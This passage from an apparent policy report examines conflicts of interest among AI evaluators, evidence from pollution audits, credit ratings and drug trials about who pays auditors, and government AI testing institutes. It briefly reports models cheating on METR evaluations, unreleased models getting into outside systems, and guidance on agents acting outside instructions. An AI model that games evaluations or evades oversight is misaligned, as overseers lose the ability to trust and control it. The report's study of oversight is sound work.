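Family ties add to the overlap. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined Anthropic in January 2025. itbb found no evidence that Karnofsky's job had influenced the grantmaker's decisions.

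SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' safety practices, has ties to Anthropic. The newsletter itbb reports that its main funder is Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, and that an Anthropic researcher sits on SaferAI's advisory board. Anthropic consistently ranks first in SaferAI's ratings, but the ties haven't stopped SaferAI from cutting the company's score from 2.2 to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5. The newsletter also criticizes SaferAI for publishing no policy on conflicts of interest.

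These ties will probably grow. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and itbb notes that they come from the same philanthropic network that already pays for much AI safety work. Evaluators that want to avoid Anthropic money may have to turn down a growing share of available donations. METR's published rule covers employees of frontier companies but doesn't mention former employees or outside investors, whose gifts could raise the same question.

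### David Sacks's criticism of METR

David Sacks made the best-known political attack on METR's independence two days after Amodei proposed embedded evaluators. He said METR had close ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to TuttoTech's *David Sacks attacca OpenAI e Anthropic* (2026). He also argued that evaluators with so much access and authority could be used to control competitors that had not yet reached the frontier. In his view, OpenAI and Anthropic already form a duopoly, and oversight designed around their models would burden smaller companies trying to catch up.

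METR's ban on money from AI companies and their employees answers part of this criticism, and METR says its highest priority is that its assessments of companies are accurate and impartial. The investor tie that Sacks alleged does exist in a limited form, since METR has received grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn backs. The fund is one of many sources, but METR's answer would be stronger if it published the amounts.

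The ban does less to address the concern about staff, because it doesn't affect friendships or old loyalties. But Sacks's criticism would apply to almost any group qualified to do the work, because most people with experience of frontier models got it at a handful of companies. The risk to competitors would become serious only if a law gave evaluators the power to block releases.

### The monoculture argument

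Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva make a broader version of the staff argument in the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026). Kalkar and colleagues quote them as seeing "much cultural or social entanglement" between many evaluators and the employees of frontier companies. The two groups share friends, professional networks and "similar schools of thought" about which AI risks matter. Bogen and colleagues warn that this could produce an ideological "monoculture" whose members examine one another's work less critically.

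On this view, an evaluator can be honest, unpaid and willing to embarrass a company, and still overlook the same things as the company. This would show most clearly in the choice of subject. Outside evaluators concentrate on biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, which are also the main subjects of the companies' own safety policies. The CDT paper notes that the industry's proposals for outside assessment mostly target catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights and liberties. Even an excellent report on sabotage, for example, could be no help to someone whom an AI system has wrongly refused a job.

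The overlap has other possible explanations. Evaluators may study catastrophic risks because outsiders can't investigate them without a company's help, whereas academics can test a public product for bias. Donors' priorities also matter. Shared beliefs can also make evaluators harsher, since people who think AI could cause a catastrophe have little reason to reassure the public. The argument therefore explains which questions evaluators leave out better than it predicts their findings.

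Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to write down their question, methods and evidence requirements before testing begins, so that readers can see whether the evaluators' assumptions determined the result. They also want teams to include people who know the places where AI is used and the communities it affects. Their own organisations specialise in this wider kind of evaluation and would gain work from these changes. They acknowledge that nobody yet has a good way to measure ideological conflicts of interest, which are much harder to declare on a form than a shareholding.

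## What other auditing systems show about who pays

The public record on AI evaluators is too thin to show whether their findings depend on who pays them. Pollution audits, credit ratings, factory and vehicle inspections, and drug trials provide much more evidence, including one large field experiment.

### The incentive to be lenient

A simple formula, meant only as an illustration, describes the position of an evaluator whose client can replace it. The evaluator gains from leniency when

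*p* × *F* > *q* × *C*

Here *p* is the extra chance of losing the client after an honest but unfavourable report, and *F* is the client's future fees. The chance that somebody exposes a lenient report is *q*, and *C* is what exposure would cost the evaluator in fines, lost licences and lost business.

Suppose a client is worth $2 million in future fees to an evaluator, and an honest report raises the chance of losing that client by 30 percentage points. The honest report then has an expected cost of $600,000. If a lenient report has a 5% chance of being exposed, and exposure would cost the evaluator $4 million, its expected cost is $200,000, so the evaluator is $400,000 better off being lenient.

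If a central body instead chose the evaluator and paid a fixed fee whatever the report concluded, the company could no longer dismiss the evaluator, so *p* would fall to zero and honesty would cost nothing. Leniency would still have an expected cost of $200,000, so the evaluator would do better by being honest. Better checking could achieve the same result with the company still paying. If the chance of exposure rose to 25%, leniency would have an expected cost of $1 million, more than the $600,000 at stake.

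In this formula, who pays matters because the payer can usually end the relationship. A company has much less influence over an evaluator it pays but cannot replace. Even an unpaid evaluator may lose something else it needs from the company. The formula leaves out bribes, professional pride and unconscious bias.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a state in western India, introduced yearly environmental audits for heavily polluting plants. Each plant that economists later studied chose and paid a private auditor, who was supposed to visit in three seasons each year and sample the plant's waste water and chimney gases. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and the state regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants reported paying about 24,000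 rupees (roughly $480) on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost around 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the samples.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different system, run with the regulator on 473 plants. About half, chosen at random, kept the old arrangement. The researchers randomly assigned each of the others an auditor it had to accept. A central pool paid these auditors a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500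 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The researchers also sent engineers to take readings at a sample of plants that still paid their own auditors under the old system. The auditors had reported 7% of plants over the legal limit for particulates, a major air pollutant, while the engineers found 59% over it. Some 73% of the auditors' particulate readings fell just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

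The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some false reports remained, since 39% of particulate readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the plants where the pool paid them, so attracting more honest firms does not fully explain the improvement.

Plants under the new system also cut their average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because the worst plants released cleaner waste water. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Honest reports probably gave the worst polluters the most reason to clean up, because the regulator rarely took severe action over small violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases when it found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of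 cases when a plant was only slightly over.

Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a bundle, so their experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from changing the payer. Two findings suggest that other parts of the bundle also helped. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, although the researchers did not randomly assign the bonus separately. Auditors whose work had recently been back-checked also became more accurate at plants under the old system, apparently because they realised they could be checked there too.

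Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depend on one another. Paying auditors from a central pool does little if plants can still choose a lenient one. Random assignment fails if the fee does not cover the cost of sampling, and without checks an auditor can take a higher fee without doing the sampling. The experiment therefore supports redesigning the whole system much more strongly than it supports pooling the money alone.

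The researchers estimated the cost of the reform at about $1,300 per plant and, very tentatively, the benefits at $7,300. They warned that the effect could fade after two years, for instance if the engineers began to collude with the auditors. According to 3ie (2019), a research funder that supported the study, Gujarat's regulator approved random assignment, predetermined fees and rechecks in 2012 and put them into effect in January 2015.

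### Credit ratings

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Investors once paid for these ratings, but in 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in 1974. Between those changes, the two agencies often rated the same bonds while issuers paid Moody's and investors paid S&P.

*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's, which already charged issuers, gave higher ratings than S&P until S&P began charging them too. S&P's ratings then rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, and the difference disappeared. The increase occurred only for bonds that probably brought in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating.

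The higher ratings look like favouritism, but they could also be more accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examines the same change of payer and finds that agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely at predicting default than those paid by investors. It argues that a contract with the issuer should give the agency more non-public information. The two explanations are compatible, since an agency could learn more about its client and also favour it.

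More recent evidence makes it harder to explain away rating agencies' leaning toward the clients who pay them. *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?* (Herpfer and Maturana, 2025) studies loans whose interest rates rise when the borrower's credit rating falls. Under a $2.25 billion loan to Disney in 2005, for example, a downgrade from A+ to A would have cost Disney nothing, but a further downgrade to A- would have added up to about $225,000 a year in interest. If agencies judged only the risk of default, the cost to the client should not affect their decision.

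The researchers found that it did. When the cost of a downgrade was one standard deviation higher, the chance of a downgrade was 0.67 percentage points lower per quarter, a 26% reduction from the average. The effect was stronger for potentially more profitable clients, and it held when the researchers followed the same loan over time. It didn't weaken after Moody's and S&P settled with the US government over inflated ratings from before the 2008 financial crisis, although S&P's settlement alone cost $1.375 billion.

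Reputation does restrain the agencies in some cases. *For credit rating agencies, reputation matters* (Weidner, 2022), a Penn State University news release, describes a study of 537 companies between 2003 and 2015. Agencies gave more accurate, timely and cautious ratings to riskier companies, even though those companies paid them. Sam Bonsall, one of the researchers, said a mistaken rating is more noticeable when the company soon goes bankrupt, so agencies assign their best analysts to these cases. The finding is weaker evidence about companies whose ratings are unlikely to be tested so publicly.

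Making investors pay doesn't guarantee accuracy either, because investors can have their own reasons to want a high rating. Oxford Law Blogs' *Conflict of Interest in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (2022) reports that Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, tended to rate high-yield bonds more favourably, especially the kinds that insurance companies usually buy. Insurers have to hold capital against risky investments, so a generous rating can let them earn a higher return while holding less capital. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, found no consistent advantage for either system. S&P, which issuers pay, was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch, also paid by issuers, was less strict and no more accurate.

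### Factories and vehicle inspections

Clothing brands and other large buyers commission audits of their suppliers' factories to check for abuses such as child labour, unsafe buildings and unpaid wages. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, by Short, Toffel and Hugill, analysed 16,795 audits that one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories between 2004 and 2009. Auditors recorded 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid for the audit than when the buyer did (about 5.9 per audit instead of 6.5).

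The comparison is fairly good because it is based on changes within the same factory and because buyers nearly always decided who was audited and who paid. Factories therefore had little chance to shop for a lenient auditor, which may be why the effect is much smaller than in Gujarat. Other features of the audit mattered about as much as the payer. Teams reported 4% fewer violations when one of their members had audited the factory before, and mixed-gender teams reported 7% more violations than all-male teams.

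Vehicle inspections help separate the effect of paying an inspector from the effect of being able to choose one. In Chile, drivers pay private stations to inspect their cars, and the government decides how many companies may operate in each area. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) uses more than 15 million inspections of older vehicles to study what happened when a competitor arrived. Drivers paid for inspections both before and after, but the competitor's arrival let them switch companies.

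The chance of passing at an existing station rose by nearly 10 percentage points. For the emissions test alone, the pass rate rose from about 90% to 95%, so stations failed about half as many cars. The increase was largest where one company had previously been the only one in the area. It began at least six months before the competitor opened, perhaps because stations wanted to become known for easy passes. Air pollution also rose by about 20% after a competitor arrived, which suggests that many of the extra passes went to dirty cars rather than to sound cars that a monopoly would have failed.

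Earlier American studies found much smaller effects. A nearby competitor raised the pass rate by 1.8 percentage points in California and by less than 0.1 points in New York. Barahona and colleagues argue that these markets were already so competitive that one more station made little difference. If they are right, most of the damage occurs when customers first get a choice.

### Drug trials

Companies that make drugs and medical devices pay for much of the research on them. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues, combined evidence from 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies with others. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 27% more likely to report favourable efficacy results (95% confidence interval 17% to 37%) and 34% more likely to reach favourable overall conclusions (19% to 51%), though the reviewers rated the evidence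 on conclusions as low quality. There was too little evidence to tell whether sponsorship affected findings about harm.

Sponsored studies did as well as others on most standard checks for bias and better on blinding, which means keeping participants or researchers from knowing who received which treatment. Careless methods therefore did not explain the difference. However, the sponsored studies' conclusions agreed with their results less often.

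Sponsors could influence a study in ways these checks would miss, such as choosing a weak rival treatment for comparison. Companies may also pay to test products they already have good reason to expect to work, which would produce more favourable results without any distortion. That choice would not explain why the conclusions matched the results less well.

### Enron and the 2002 reform

The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron while earning millions of dollars from it in consulting fees. Tech Policy Press recounts that Andersen ignored signs of fraud, and Enron's collapse in the early 2000s destroyed thousands of jobs and pensions. In the formula, consulting work adds to *F*, because an auditor that upsets its client may lose both the audit and the consulting work.

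A study of Indian credit rating agencies supports this concern. After a 2010 rule made the agencies disclose their fees, Baghai and Becker (2018), in *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest*, compared different agencies' ratings of the same company in the same year. Agencies that also sold the company consulting or other services rated it an average of 0.3 steps higher on the rating scale. Companies that bought these services also defaulted more often than others with the same rating, so the higher ratings don't seem to have reflected better knowledge of the client.

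The US Congress responded to Enron and other scandals with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It put the auditors of public companies under a nonprofit oversight body that decides who may audit, investigates misconduct and sets fines. It also restricted the other services that auditors may sell to the companies they audit. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, wanted to require companies to change auditors periodically, but the final law did not include this. The reform made it riskier for auditors to be lenient and reduced the extra income they could lose by being strict, but companies still hire and pay their own auditors.

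Accenture has a similar conflict of interest at Anthropic, but much of the income it could lose comes from Anthropic's customers rather than from Anthropic.

### What carries over to AI evaluation

The percentages from these fields can't be applied to AI, but the same incentive probably exists there and is in some ways stronger. AI evaluators have so few possible clients that losing one would hurt them more than it would have hurt an auditor in Gujarat. An evaluator that takes no fees can still lose its access to models and staff, a risk that METR has admitted influenced its work. A pooled fund could replace a company's fees, but it would not remove this pressure unless evaluators also had a secure right of access.

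Back-checks would also be harder because AI evaluation has no equally settled standard. In Gujarat, two teams could measure the same pollutant at the same outlet and compare it with a legal limit. In AI evaluation, METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol showed that a choice about how to count cheating can change a score by a large multiple. Two honest evaluators could therefore publish very different numbers, so disagreement alone would not show that one of them had been lenient.

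Some AI results are easy to recheck. If a company keeps the exact version of a model, another team can rerun an automated test under the same conditions, whereas auditors can't remeasure smoke that has already dispersed. But rerunning a test does little to check whether the evaluator asked the right question or drew a fair conclusion. The drug trials suggest that a sponsor can still affect a study whose methods look sound.

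Reputation may work better for AI evaluators than it did for Gujarat's auditors. AI evaluators are few, specialists read their reports closely, and those that depend on donors could lose support if they seemed too friendly to a company. Duflo and colleagues think auditors have better incentives in concentrated markets, but they note that reputation has not kept even very concentrated American markets reliably honest without regulation. Reputation also depends on mistakes coming to light. A bankruptcy can expose a generous credit rating within a year. But if an evaluator wrongly clears a dangerous model, the mistake may never be discovered, or may be discovered only after serious harm.

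Random assignment would need changes as well. Few groups can test frontier models, and each needs time to learn a company's systems. Financial auditors also need time to learn a client's books, so Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning them for longer than a year. But overly long assignments are risky, since auditors in the factory audits reported fewer violations when they returned to the same site.

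An assigned evaluator might also get less cooperation than one the company chose. METR works inside Anthropic and OpenAI with their consent, whereas Gujarat's regulator could close a plant that failed to submit an audit. Plants in Gujarat reduced their pollution mainly when an honest report was likely to bring a severe penalty. METR had no vote on the release of GPT-5.6 Sol, so even a fully independent report would have left the decision with OpenAI.

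## Government testing institutes

Many governments now employ their own AI evaluators, but most have much less power over AI companies than Gujarat's environmental regulator had over polluting plants. The American and British institutes test frontier models by agreement with the companies. Of the eight public bodies compared in this section, only the European Union's AI Office can legally demand access to a model.

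### What a government host provides and what it costs

Government evaluators can work with classified information. Before testing whether a model would help someone build a weapon, evaluators have to work out which steps real attackers usually fail at. The AI Security Institute wrote in 2024 that this often requires highly sensitive information about specific paths to harm and the people who might follow them. Intelligence and defence agencies hold some of that information and can't share it with a nonprofit whose staff lack security clearances. A government can also bring in its own weapons specialists and run tests on classified systems.

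A government-funded institute does not depend on fees from the companies it tests, so it lacks the simplest reason to be lenient. But unless a law requires companies to give it access, they can withdraw that access, as they can with METR.

Housing evaluators in government also gives politicians control over them. A minister can replace an institute's director, change the list of risks it studies or hold back a report. Legislators set its budget, and it struggles to match the salary and shares that frontier companies offer. Secret information that improves a test can also make the result impossible to publish. The US Commerce Department's AI testing centre has had most of these problems since April 2026.

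### The US centre, 2023 to May 2026

President Biden's administration founded the centre in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. It placed the institute in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and technical standards. Because NIST is not a regulator, the institute relied on voluntary agreements, and signed its first with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. In April of that year, it agreed with its British counterpart, UK AISI, to test models jointly, share access to them and exchange staff. The two institutes then evaluated an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet together in November and OpenAI's o1 in December.

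In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The department complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. It said innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", as quoted in ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*. The testing changed little. CAISI kept testing for the same dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

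Its other duties moved further from safety. In March 2026, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the centre: spreading AI through the US economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. These duties give the centre an interest in American models selling well abroad, much as Accenture has an interest in its clients adopting Claude. But the government also has strong reasons to want accurate tests for weapons and cyberattacks, so the promotional role does not necessarily make those tests lenient.

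Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, became director in April 2026, having moved across the country and given up Anthropic equity to take the job. The White House forced Burns out after four days, reportedly because of the Anthropic connection. The administration was in a bitter dispute with Anthropic, which had refused to loosen its models' limits on autonomous weapons for the Pentagon.

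Governments could reasonably require people who have just left a frontier company to wait before judging its models. Such a rule would apply to former employees of every company and take effect before an appointment. The White House instead removed one person, who had already given up their shares, during a dispute with one company. This may discourage other researchers who would have to take a large pay cut to enter government.

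Chris Fall took over CAISI and announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May. The centre had also renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, so all five companies now allowed it to test models before release. CAISI said it had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. Developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Specialists from other agencies could join the tests, and the agreements allowed testing in classified environments. In the announcement, CAISI did not say how many of the evaluations had led a company to change a model or delay its release.

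### The order to stop publishing

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a second system for testing models. It directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to develop a classified way of measuring models' cyber capabilities and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Under a voluntary framework, developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that the order ruled out using the framework to require licences or advance approval. The NSA's director would decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers.

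About a week later, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while the government put the order into effect, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times and based on unnamed sources. White House officials had also told the centre to take down its announcement of the May agreements. The centre continued to test models for the government.

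The article gives two explanations. The official one is that the administration was coordinating its agencies and giving more weight to national security. Some officials instead thought Cairncross and allies were trying to take over model evaluation, and were annoyed that the order seemed to give the centre's existing work to a new group. Both explanations could be true, since someone who thinks security agencies should control testing would also want them to control what the public learns.

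OpenAI defended the centre and asked for it to be given more money and responsibility. The company already knew the staff, and analysts thought national security officials might be quicker than the centre to delay a release. OpenAI's support is therefore poor evidence of how strict the centre was. David Sacks warned that overzealous testing could slow innovation, whoever carried it out.

The centre also had little influence on the government's most important decisions about models that year. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes how the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, which took them offline for a time, and delayed GPT-5.6 before approving it. The government had shown that it could stop a frontier model, which no outside evaluator can do, but the centre seems to have tested the Anthropic model only days before the controls took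 effect. Cabinet members, White House staff, business leaders and Sacks then fought over the outcome, and the test results seem to have mattered little.

### Ten million dollars

Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the centre in the 2026 fiscal year. Transformer puts the centre's funding at about $15 million, because it also received a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a government technology fund. METR received almost as much in contributions in 2024.

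In June the House science committee unanimously approved a bill to give the centre its first basis in law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. He also withdrew a proposal to remove a cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money.

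A statute would make it harder for a future administration to abolish the centre or quietly give its work to another agency. It would do less to prevent events like those of 2026 unless it also protected the director's post and set rules for publication. The bill orders a study of moving the centre out of NIST, and some legislators have discussed moving it out of the Commerce Department altogether, because the department's purpose is to promote economic growth. A more ambitious draft would have the centre license private evaluators.

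### Questions from Congress

Members of both parties objected to the new arrangements. On 30 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to the White House asking it to let the centre publish again as far as possible (Office of Sen. Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The centre had published security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and Budd argued that American businesses could use those findings to avoid unsafe products, which they could not do if the results were classified.

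Fall resigned in July after three months, Mullick (2026) reported in *Indian American Arvind Raman named Trump's AI safety chief*. Two weeks after NIST (2026) announced that Arvind Raman, an engineering dean, had been confirmed as its head, he also became the centre's acting director.

More letters followed in August. Five Democratic senators questioned the administration's opaque standards for judging a model's security risk, according to *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Sen. Mark Warner's office. After several unreleased models had got into outside systems, Sen. Jim Banks, a Republican, wrote to the Treasury secretary and asked the administration to consider ways to gain more visibility into such models, according to his office's *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models* (2026).

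The most detailed questions came from Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, who asked Lutnick to justify the changes of director, the removal of documents about the company agreements and the block on publishing assessments (Khanna, 2026). Khanna also pointed to a gap in the centre's work on Chinese models. Under Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan, the centre was supposed to study whether these models repeated Communist Party talking points or censored their answers, and to publish the results where appropriate, but its latest evaluations reportedly left this out. The restrictions therefore seem to have affected even a subject the administration had chosen.

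### Closer to the White House

By October the centre had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* explains that the change reflects the administration's practice of calling AI "super intelligence".

On 12 October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, head of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, according to a Reuters summary carried by CNA. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited the two men to help manage the centre. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department and wanted the centre's leaders closer to where the administration made AI decisions.

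In November, the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* cited two former officials who said that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer AP's specific questions about the centre.

Supporters of the move think that working near the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The handling of Mythos supports their view, because others made the decision and the centre's technical knowledge had little effect on it. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, also worries that treating model safety as a national security matter justifies secrecy and pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

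The critics have the better evidence so far. White House officials had removed a director and stopped publication before the reported move, while the promised influence and money were only possibilities. Having a powerful patron is also risky. Cairncross, one of the two people to whom the centre's officials were supposed to report, lost the cyber job in November, within weeks of the plan becoming public. Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages* reports that Trump supported the dismissal because Cairncross lacked the credentials for the job.

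### What the centre still publishes

The Associated Press's November report that the centre had stopped publishing its research was too broad. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, after the reported order. In July the centre and UK AISI published a preliminary joint assessment of Kimi K3, another Chinese model. They found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

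Both models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them, and the centre needed no company's permission to test them. A critical finding about a Chinese competitor also did not embarrass the administration. The centre has published much less about the American models that five companies let it examine before release.

The centre also publishes guidance. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for companies whose AI agents might act outside their instructions. It defines a control incident as an agent taking significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break the operator's limits or weaken human oversight. The definition excludes cases where an attacker tricks the agent into misbehaving.

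The guidance advises companies to assume that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses in their security. It recommends restricting each agent to the systems its task requires, routing any internet traffic through a monitored gateway, and building ways to halt agents quickly. It also advises companies to work with independent evaluators and notify the government of incidents. This advice was useful after the Hugging Face break-in, but the public cannot tell from a general guide which companies follow it.

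In late October the data company Scale published a chemistry benchmark made with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). NIST has since opened a draft guide to measuring how much AI helps people carry out a task, with comments invited until February 2027. According to its web page, the centre is still responsible for leading unclassified evaluations of national security risks. The centre therefore keeps a public role, though security agencies now run the classified testing and it had no permanent director in early November.

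### UK AISI

Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so its evaluators answer to a minister. It grew out of a government taskforce that began work in the summer of 2023. By May 2024 it had more than 30 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. That month it announced plans for an office in San Francisco, partly to recruit more technical staff.

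The British institute has a much larger budget than the US centre. The Associated Press says the US centre's $10 million is about an eighth of the British budget. Transformer uses a higher US figure, $15 million, and puts the British budget at almost six times that. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million a year. Transformer also reports that the British institute has more than three times as many staff as the US centre.

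The institute has no greater power to compel access, however. OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind provide models under voluntary agreements, and CEPA, a Washington think tank, notes that the institute cannot impose decisions on companies or on the government. CEPA says the institute's hiring from leading laboratories has helped win the companies' trust, but this hiring also gives it the same close ties to the industry that critics see at METR.

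According to CEPA, the institute has tested more than 30 frontier models and found major safety gaps in every leading one. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, the institute found more than a dozen weaknesses that could have let users get help with biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed all of them. In April 2026, the institute was the only evaluator outside the United States to receive Claude Mythos. It published its results within a week and warned that the model could break into previously secure critical infrastructure.

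OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable credit the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and the US centre with none. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference between the two, because companies choose what goes into their system cards and some American findings may be secret. But public credit matters to an evaluator's reputation, and the US centre is getting very little of it.

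The institute uses several methods that need specialists. Experts sometimes probe a model with a fixed scenario, such as the steps of a particular crime, and sometimes start with a broad goal, such as making a lot of money, and see how far the model can pursue it. Uplift studies compare people who use a model with people who have only ordinary tools such as internet search. The institute also scores models on different tasks from those it uses to improve their performance, because reusing the same tasks could overstate what a model can do. In 2024 it thought the science was still too young for an evaluator to certify a model as safe.

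The UK's AI Security Institute publishes much of its testing work. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, draws on two years of tests. Inspect, its software for building and running evaluations, has been freely available since 2024, so outsiders can examine the tools even when they can't see the most sensitive results. The institute also funds research elsewhere. In February 2026, a £27 million fund it runs with partners announced its first 60 projects on AI alignment.

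British ministers influence the institute's choice of subjects. In October 2024 it was studying weapons, cyberattacks, autonomous systems and social effects, including whether models could manipulate people's beliefs. When the government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name in February 2025, it announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This was a political decision, but independent academics can do much of the testing on those subjects, so the loss was smaller than if the institute had dropped biological weapons.

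The British institute's leaders also have close ties to the centre of government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and its director, Adam Beaumont, was chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. In Transformer's view, such links help the institute's work reach other parts of government. The institute has so far published regularly, so closeness to political leaders does not by itself explain why the US centre publishes less. The British institute does depend on the companies' goodwill. In December 2025 it signed a new research agreement with Google DeepMind, whose models it continues to test.

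### Ministries, universities and a regulator

Other governments have put their evaluators in different places. Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France, Kenya, Australia and the European Union joined Britain and the United States in founding an international network in 2024. The table covers six of the network's founders, the European Union's AI Office, and India, whose government announced an institute in January 2025. "None" in the last column means that the evaluator itself cannot order a company to hand over a model.

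| Evaluator | Host | Legal footing | Power to demand access |
|---|---|---|---|
| US centre | NIST, a standards agency in the Commerce Department | No statute of its own | None |
| UK AISI | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | No statute of its own | None |
| EU AI Office | European Commission, which enforces the EU's AI Act | AI Act | Yes, for general-purpose models |
| Japan's institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the economy ministry | Government decision, 2024 | None |
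| South Korea's institute | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state-funded research body | Founded in 2024; the AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, provides for such an institute | None; the science ministry holds the regulatory powers |
| Singapore's institute | Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University | Government designation, 2024 | None |
| Canada's institute | Federal industry ministry, with research through the nonprofit CIFAR and the National Research Council | Government programme, 2024 | None |
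| India's institute | The electronics ministry's IndiaAI Mission, working with a network of universities and research institutes | Government programme, 2025 | None |

The AI Office is the exception because it belongs to a regulator. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from a company. If those don't settle whether the company is complying, or if a model may pose a serious risk across the EU, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The Commission can demand access to the model through an API or to its source code. It can also require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

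These enforcement powers took effect only in August 2026, so the AI Office has had little time to use them. It also needs enough skilled people to run demanding tests, and it already buys some outside expertise, including from METR. The law requires officials to protect trade secrets, so a compulsory evaluation won't necessarily produce a public report. Still, a company that disliked the AI Office's findings could not respond by refusing further testing.

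Singapore and South Korea housed their testing institutes in research organisations. Such organisations can employ academics more easily than a ministry can, and their staff expect to publish. They are only partly independent of ministers, though, because the government still decides whether to keep funding the work. A university institute also has less to offer an American company than an institute that can draw on its own country's intelligence services.

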